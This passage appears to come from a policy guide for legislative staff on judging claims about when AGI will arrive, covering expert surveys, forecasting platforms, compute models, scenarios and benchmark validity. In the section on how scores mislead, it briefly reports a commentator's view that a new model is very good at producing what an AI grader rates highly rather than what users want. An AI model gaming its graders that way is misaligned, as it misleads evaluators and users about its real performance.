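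Anthropic's prediction shows why staff should keep a forecast's original wording. In Salvaggio's account, Amodei defined AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields". The 2026 prospectus uses "nearly all cognitive domains", a somewhat harder standard. If the company announces next spring that Powerful AI has or hasn't arrived, an office should judge the forecast by the 2025 definition.

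OpenAI's target was a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman said at the time that the company might miss it. A congressional office could still ask OpenAI which tasks its AI intern was supposed to do unaided and which of them it can do now.

### The hype critique

Some critics think talk of near-term AGI is mainly a way to sell AI. AI Now argues that promising a breakthrough that is always just ahead keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm existing systems do. It also faults people who warn about extinction for making flawed products sound all-powerful. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic's critics call this "doom marketing". AI Now's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan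 would dominate AI, but it did not meet even its own goals.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why the promise of AGI persists despite disappointments. He defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilization that are too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Investors in young technology companies are used to funding products that don't exist yet. A vague goal also lets promoters change the details when something fails, which they couldn't do with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin.

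This accurately describes undated promises but fits dated forecasts much less well. Anyone can check by next spring whether "late 2026 or early 2027" was right, and Musk's dates have already been publicly proven wrong. The critique is therefore another reason to insist on dates.

Salvaggio also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect someone to find a better method within five years. The survey also came out in March 2025, before most of the progress that changed other experts' minds.

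The Trump administration has made a similar critique. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. In September 2026, he replied that the companies needed no permission to slow down. That reply in effect judges the companies by whether they will give up anything to act on their warnings, and Anthropic's behavior gives him some support. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic released its most powerful model yet ten days after Amodei's appeal. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive, and that in a sample week in July, safety work got 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

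But the new release is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because a company that sincerely feared the technology might also refuse to slow down alone and let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is more informative, since the company didn't wait for its competitors to do the same. It has also accepted a costly fight with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which suggests that it will take losses for some of its principles, though the dispute has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

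### Why a motive does not make a claim false

People with a stake in a claim about AGI may still be right. Companies might predict AGI because they benefit from hype, and their opponents might deny it because they distrust regulation, whether or not it is coming. These motives are not evidence about the technology.

A motive makes a statement less informative, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030, and a company then announces that AGI will arrive by that date. The numbers below are illustrative.

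- If the company would say this whether or not it was true, the official has learned nothing and should stay at 20 percent.
- If the company would say it 90 percent of the time when true and 60 percent of the time when false, the estimate should rise to about 27 percent.
- Now suppose the company instead gives up six months of sales from a new model because it thinks AGI is close. If it would do that 30 percent of the time when true and only 6 percent of the time when false, the estimate should rise to about 56 percent.

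The estimate does not fall in any of these cases. An official is mistaken to think AGI is less likely because an interested company predicted it, unless the company is more likely to make that prediction when it is false. The same arithmetic applies to a chip seller who calls AGI a fantasy. It also explains why statements against a speaker's own interest deserve extra attention. One example is Anthropic's admission to investors that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned.

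### Questions for a witness

Staff can ask both enthusiasts and skeptics these questions, preferably in writing before a hearing so that witnesses have time to find the figures.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What have you seen that the public has not, and who outside your organization has checked it? | Names the model, the test and the outside evaluator, or admits that nobody has checked | "If you could see what we see, you would agree" |
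| What do you and your employer gain if we believe you? | Lists shares, contracts, grants and bills that would help | "We only want what is best for humanity" |
| Which dated predictions have you made before, and what happened? | Gives the original wording and includes the misses | Mentions only successes, or "I have been saying this for years" |
| Have you told investors the same thing? | Points to the passage in a filing, or explains why it is weaker there | "The lawyers write those documents" |
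| What have you given up because you believe this? | A delayed product, a lost job, a bet | A description of the organization's values |
| What changed your mind most in the past year? | One result, and how far it moved the estimate | "Everything has confirmed my view" |
| Who is the best-informed person who disagrees with you, and why? | Names someone and states the argument fairly | "No serious person disagrees" |
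| What should we see within twelve months if you are right, but not if you are wrong? | An event or a number that the other side would accept as a test | "Rapid progress will continue", or "The hype will fade" |
| If your date is wrong by ten years, do you still want the same policy? | Says which parts would still be worth their cost and which would not | Repeats the date |

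## Reading forecasts of when AGI will arrive

A published forecast usually combines many people's judgments or replaces them with a calculation, so one speaker's motives matter less than in testimony. But the forecast date still depends on who took part, exactly what the organizers asked, and how they turned the answers into a single year.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted dates come from surveys of people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of these researchers, roughly 15 percent of those they invited. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more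 cheaply than people, which Grace's team called "full automation of labor". Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. In the survey a year earlier, the 50 percent dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The 2047 date for machines that can do every task is hard to reconcile with the 2116 date for full automation of occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but Grace's team told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. More likely, respondents pictured different things when they read the two questions, and few had already worked out a forecast. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question can move the median by ten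 to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. An official can conclude that in 2023 many researchers took AGI within a few decades seriously, but should not rely on the exact year.

Survey results also depend on who responds. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and North Americans in about 74. The median forecast can therefore shift between surveys because different people replied. One remedy is to question the same people again, as in a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their forecasts of human-level AI had hardly changed since 2016.

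AI researchers may have no special ability to predict AI. "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", the 2017 survey paper, raises this doubt and cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. Its reasons for optimism are that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular, and that combining many forecasts is usually more accurate than picking one at random.

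The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest, because respondents gave them a year after ChatGPT came out, long before AI agents could finish a day's work.

### Expert panels, crowd platforms and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions every month to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts come from computer science, economics, industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

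*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's most recent AGI forecast, made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

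A staffer who writes "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The same calculation gives 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050.

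The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, and such questions are easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute itself reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question was about how panelists would describe progress in 2030. In a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report.

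On crowd platforms, anyone can enter a forecast and earn points for accuracy. The best known is Metaculus, where about 1,900 people have estimated when developers will announce the first "general AI system". In the second half of 2026 their median was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That median is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's date, but the two forecasts are about different events. The Metaculus question requires a system to pass several tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Sarma and colleagues think these questions are narrower because their criteria must be ones anyone can verify, and that this probably makes the forecast dates earlier. People who sign up to forecast AI may also be unusually enthusiastic about it.

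The number of forecasters is also worth checking. Only 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) when their median was December 2035. In a briefing, that date would look as solid as one from 1,900 people. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, also points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so the displayed median lags behind what active forecasters believe.

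In prediction markets, people bet money on their forecasts, which rewards accuracy but distorts prices on distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI exists by then, and traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. Even a trader certain of AGI by 2040 would pay only about 58 cents in 2026, so a price of 58 cents wouldn't mean a 58 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on such distant questions, which makes it easier for a wealthy participant with a stake in AI companies to move the price.

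### Models based on compute

Some forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI and how quickly developers are approaching that amount. The landmark example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra projected the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency). She then made several guesses at the amount needed for AGI, one of them based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches that average.

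Small changes in a forecast's assumptions can move the predicted date by years. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a million times more effective compute than today's best model. Developers will reach that level in about thirteen years if effective compute triples every year, or in six if it grows tenfold. If AGI instead needs a billion times more, they will take about nineteen years at the slower rate and nine at the faster one.

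Cotra's central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten now calls that about twenty years too late, though the report was right that compute would drive progress. Sarma and colleagues attribute the error to compute and efficiency both growing faster than she assumed, and cite updated calculations that center on about 2030. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

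Models that forecast AGI from growth in compute are easier to challenge than surveys because every assumption is visible. They combine measurable growth in compute with an estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which nobody has measured. The most useful question an official can ask about a date from such a model is how it would change if AGI needed a thousand times as much compute as the model assumes.

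### Written scenarios

A scenario is a story about how AGI might arrive. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes events nearly month by month. AI agents take over AI research at a leading company and produce superhuman systems by the end of 2027. The story then has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down. The year in the title was roughly the one the authors thought most likely, but their median estimate was later.

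Scenarios make people think through consequences that a forecast date leaves out, such as who would be in charge of an AI company's systems at that time. They also tend to persuade more than they should, because added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11 percent chance of happening as written. If one step fails, AGI might still arrive by another route. Staff can use a scenario to list events to watch for, and should ask its authors separately how likely they think those events are.

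### Reading a whole distribution

In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These are different events, although AI that surpassed every expert would presumably make full automation possible soon afterwards. Treating them as one event gives a rough distribution of 20 percent before 2029, 30 percent from 2029 through 2040, and 50 percent later or never.

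The headline "Erdil expects AGI in 2040" would leave out the one-in-five chance that it arrives within about two years. A security agency planning its next budget needs to know about that chance. An education department might care more about the even chance that full automation has not happened by the end of 2040.

The distribution also shows why a forecaster's date can move later even if the forecaster made no mistake. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2029, the 20 percent chance that Erdil gave to earlier years no longer applies. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then 30 out of the remaining 80, or about 38 percent, so his median would have to move beyond 2040 even if he had learned nothing else.

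Published ranges can also make the future look more certain than experts think it is. When the institute reports the range covering the middle half of its experts' answers, that range reflects disagreement among the experts but not each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that these two sources contributed about equally to the total variation.

The main forecasts in this section look very different side by side:

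| Who and when | Event | Median date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, fall 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10 percent by 2027 |
| AI researchers, fall 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 10 percent by 2037 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that affordable commercial AI outperforms leading professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 25 percent by 2039, 75 percent by 2065, on the same condition |
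| Metaculus users, second half of 2026 | A system passes a fixed set of tests, including a physical one | November 2030 | 25 percent by March 2028, 75 percent by October 2036 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 20 percent before 2029 that AI surpasses every expert |

An average of these dates would have no meaning. The average of the two 2023 medians is about 2081, a year that neither group gave for anything. If the other rows were added, the result would depend mostly on how many easy and hard targets the analyst happened to include. Averaging makes sense only for forecasts of the same event, and then it is better to average the probabilities for a given year than the dates. If one forecaster gives 60 percent by 2030 and another gives 20 percent, an official who trusts them equally should use 40 percent.

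### How accurate forecasters have been

Some early predictions of AGI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. The experts' dates were similar to the amateurs' and to those in predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias, though they caution that the data are limited. A date that far away is close enough to attract interest, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

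But forecasters have underestimated AI progress on shorter-term questions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters expected the top score on a competition mathematics benchmark to be about 13 percent by June 2022, but it was about 50 percent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a similar result. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting various dangers and discussing their answers. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 percent, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

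More recent forecasts were also too slow, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but only slightly, since what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and one unexpectedly fast year can make every cautious forecaster look bad.

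The expert panel may again be underestimating how quickly AI is improving. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

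The failed AGI dates and the underestimated test scores are consistent with each other. So far, AGI forecasts could only be proven wrong by being too early, because nobody can show that a date was too late until AGI exists. Near-term questions are a fairer test because forecasts can be shown wrong in either direction by the deadline. On those questions, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. But most of the questions are about test scores, and someone who underestimates scores could still be right that AI will take much longer to do useful work.

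### A worked case: the Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September of that year, the LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert's estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave at most 30 percent.

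AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20. Two groups of specialists confirmed the proof by computer the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

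Suppose an official had equally trusted two experts, one who gave 81 percent by 2040 and one who gave 30 percent. The result favors the first by 81 to 30, so the official should now place about 73 percent of their trust in that expert. The 2030 forecasts are more informative. The top quarter of experts gave at least 50 percent and the bottom quarter at most 10 percent, and comparing 50 with 10 raises the more confident expert's share to 83 percent. In both cases the official should shift their trust substantially but still give the skeptic meaningful weight.

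The panelists' reasons are at least as informative as their numbers. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company, working with mathematicians, had nearly solved one of the problems and expected to finish within about eighteen months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He was wrong about the company and slightly off on the date, but he was far closer than the panel. Skeptics mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. They argued that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. The historical rate was a poor guide because it came from a period when only people were doing the work.

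Some low forecasts reflected the Clay Institute's prize schedule rather than AI's abilities. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and several panelists thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. They may still prove right for that reason. Murphy and colleagues' rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute, and a majority of five mathematicians must agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A panelist could therefore have been badly wrong about AI and still score well, or the reverse.

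The case is also limited as evidence about AGI. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard those that fail. Few office jobs offer such a clear test of success. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The experts who gave 81 percent may have understood mathematics better than the others without knowing more about the rest of the economy.

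Scoring questions before their deadlines also favors optimists. A question with a 2040 deadline can come out "yes" in any year up to then, but it can't come out "no" until 2040. If an office scores only the long-range questions that have already been decided, nearly all of them will be "yes", and whoever gave the highest probabilities will look best. To avoid this, staff should wait until a deadline has passed and then score every question that had that deadline.

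### Why forecasts have moved earlier

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier in surveys, on crowd platforms and in compute models. Sarma and colleagues consider this agreement stronger evidence because the methods are independent. But the forecasts are likely to share errors, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modelers read the same news and often one another's work. Two survey medians moved 13 and 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT had surprised nearly everyone.

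Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, five forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

Cotra's report and the LEAP panel are also connected through Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, which employed Cotra when she wrote the report and helped pay for the panel. But the panel's median date for AGI is still 2050, which is later than the foundation would have hoped for if it had wanted early dates.

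The forecasts haven't moved steadily, either. In 2020, the median forecast among Metaculus users was about 2070. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) from February 2025 shows April 2030, and a copy stored a year later by Longterm Wiki shows April 2033. By the second half of 2026, the date had moved earlier again, to November 2030. Anyone who extended the trend in early 2025 would have wrongly expected an earlier date the following year. Among experts who answered the panel's questions in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

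Forecasters can also overreact. After the Riemann proof, the prediction-market probability that someone would settle P versus NP (another Millennium problem) before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. thezvi calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5 percent was too low.

Still, the general shift has a factual basis. Developers increased effective compute faster than Cotra had assumed, and AI exceeded forecasters' predictions on the near-term questions that can now be checked. Most plausibly, several groups corrected a similar mistake after seeing much the same evidence. The shift is therefore good evidence that AI has progressed faster than most experts expected, but weak evidence for any particular AGI arrival date.

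### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AGI can help bring it about. If investors believe AGI is near, they pay for more chips and data centers, and the extra compute makes an early arrival more likely.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a small example of this, because a rumor helped to produce it even though the people acting on the rumor doubted the attempt would succeed. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumors that two of them had been solved. The company ran as many as 10,000 agents at once and spent millions of dollars on computing. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of its researchers.

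A warning can have the opposite effect. If Amodei's appeal in September leads companies to slow down and powerful AI arrives two years later than it otherwise would have, his forecast will look wrong partly because people believed it. The 2023 survey avoids this problem by asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Its dates therefore don't account for a treaty or a ban, so critics can't fairly cite them as evidence that such measures would fail.

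An office considering a policy can ask the same forecaster for two probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 if Congress does nothing and the chance if it passes the bill. If the answers are 40 and 38 percent, the forecaster thinks the bill would barely affect when AGI arrives, and its supporters need to justify it by how it would make AGI safer.

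## Judging test results and demonstrations

People who think AGI is near often cite high test scores, and people who doubt it often cite embarrassing failures. An official can't rerun the tests but can ask about a result's validity, which is how well it supports the claim someone draws from it.

### The Stanford HAI method

Salaudeen and colleagues propose three steps for judging a claim based on test results. The first is to decide whether the claim concerns something testers can measure directly (a "criterion", such as accuracy in arithmetic) or something abstract (a "construct", such as intelligence). The second is to write the claim out in full, and the third is to compare it with what the testers did. A high score on a standardized math test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but a high score on Olympiad problems is weaker evidence that it reasons like an expert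 mathematician, because such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

For the comparison they suggest five questions, one for each kind of validity:

- Content validity: do the test questions cover everything that the claim covers?
- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with a measure that people already have good reason to trust?
- Construct validity: does the test measure the ability in question, or something else, such as skill at multiple-choice exams?
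- External validity: would the result hold in other settings, with different users and messier problems?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the score, and who is worse off if they misread it?

European regulators can already use benchmark results to classify AI models by risk. If they misread a score, they could restrict a safe system or clear a dangerous one.

The method is easiest to follow when applied to the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only about 65 percent right. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on a high score.

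The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark mostly supports this claim, because experts chose the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. The main danger is that readers will mistake a high score for expertise.

GPQA scores are incomplete evidence for the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields. The test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and picking one of four answers is easier than producing one. Testers could fill these gaps by adding more fields and open-ended questions.

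GPQA scores do little to support the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability. To test that claim, testers would need to cover many kinds of reasoning, compare the scores with other established reasoning tests, and try problems outside science, such as logic puzzles and philosophical arguments. They could also check whether GPQA scores predict results on real graduate exams.

The score is the same in all three cases, and only the conclusion drawn from it changes. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, so another reader might be stricter about the narrow claim. But they name the missing evidence in each case, so staff know what to request. They also want developers to state, before deploying AI in areas such as healthcare, which claims their tests are meant to support and why.

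### How scores mislead

Even a well-matched test can give a misleading score. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may simply reproduce the answers. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this problem, called contamination, across widely used tests. They recommend tests that get new questions every month, and questions that evaluators keep under strict access controls. An office can ask whether a model does worse on questions written after its training ended.

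Mistakes in a test's answer key can help expose contamination. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that got the physics right every time would therefore score about 84 percent on that set. A much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the answers, or that it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

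A test also stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. Two models that score 97 and 98 percent may differ greatly in ability. Saturation can make progress seem to have stopped, or lead people to mistake a near-perfect score for complete mastery of a skill.

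Developers can train a model on problems very similar to those in a test, which can raise its score without improving the ability being tested. They can also choose which scores to publish. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's charts for its newest model are somewhat selected to flatter it, as such charts always are. He also finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If an AI system marked a test, staff should ask whether people checked a sample of the marks.

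A claim that a model is "better than human experts" depends on which people took the test and how hard they tried. They may have been contractors who had an hour, no colleagues to consult and little reason to care about the result. A model that scored 70 percent on GPQA, a science test, would beat the experts who took it while getting three questions in ten wrong. Policymakers can ask how many people took the test, how they were paid and whether they had their usual tools.

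A model's test score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets at each problem. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A company could truthfully report either 10 percent or 88 percent. The higher number is relevant if somebody can easily recognize the right answer among the 20, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes. Otherwise, the user has no way to choose among the answers.

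Whoever gives a demonstration has chosen the task, may have rehearsed it many times, and usually presents no numbers. Before a briefing, staff can ask how often the demonstration failed, what help people gave, and whether they can bring their own task. They should be equally careful with a screenshot of a chatbot saying something foolish, since a model that is right 99 percent of the time still makes about ten mistakes in every thousand answers.

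### Three measures that give different pictures

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, designed *Humanity's First Exam* to test how reliably models do things that people find easy. They built its 544 questions from ones that some model had already gotten wrong, then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

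A drop from 97 to 86 percent matters because small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent made an uncorrected mistake on 3 percent of its steps, it would get through 50 steps without one only about 22 percent of the time. This calculation is pessimistic, since agents catch many of their own mistakes, but it explains how a model can pass nearly every short test and still be unreliable on long work. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

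The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is much closer to paid work. Its tasks are real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects in which judges consider the AI's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

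That is very fast progress on work that clients had paid for. It supports the claim that the best agent can now do a large minority of such projects to a professional standard, but not the claim that AI can do 41 percent of jobs. A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a finished product, while most employees also have to work out what needs doing and coordinate with colleagues. The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, and a client who can't tell which ones would have to check them all.

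METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can handle, based on the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in research and software engineering. METR times people on the tasks, runs each agent on them several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length where the curve shows a 50 percent chance of success.

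A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't cover everything that a person can do in five hours. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

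The human comparison is a weak point. METR's contractors are professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they come to each task without background, like a new hire. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long a true expert would need, which makes the horizons look longer. It also mostly averages successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and may make the horizons look shorter. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the comparison group is so small and biased, and the tasks so contrived, that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That criticism seems too strong for comparing one model with another, because every model is tested on the same tasks and against the same human times, but it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about jobs directly from a horizon.

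| Measure | What the AI has to do | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Answer questions that are easy for people | 96 to 98 percent on one try, 86 percent when answers must be consistent | Difficult work |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects | 2.5 percent in October 2025, 41.3 percent in November 2026 | Work inside an organization |
| Time horizon | Complete self-contained technical tasks of various lengths | About a work week at 50 percent success in November 2026 | Reliability, and work that is hard to check |

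### Projecting the time horizon

Forecasters like time horizons because they have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. To estimate how long it will take to reach a target horizon, forecasters multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If we round that to five hours, four doublings would raise it to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 hours, or two work weeks. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, this would take 28 months, until April 2028. More recent models had been doubling their horizons about every four months, and at that rate it would take 16 months, until April 2027, a year earlier.

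A partial answer came eleven months later, when METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 5 to 40 hours takes three doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until September 2027, so the faster trend has been much more accurate so far.

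Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the projection becomes:

| Target | Doublings | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two work weeks) | 1 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 160 hours (about a work month) | 2 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (about a work year) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The dates look more precise than they are. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

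By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR has since added much longer tasks, but paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive, and Faisal notes that most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates. The work-week figure is therefore less reliable than the five-hour figure was.

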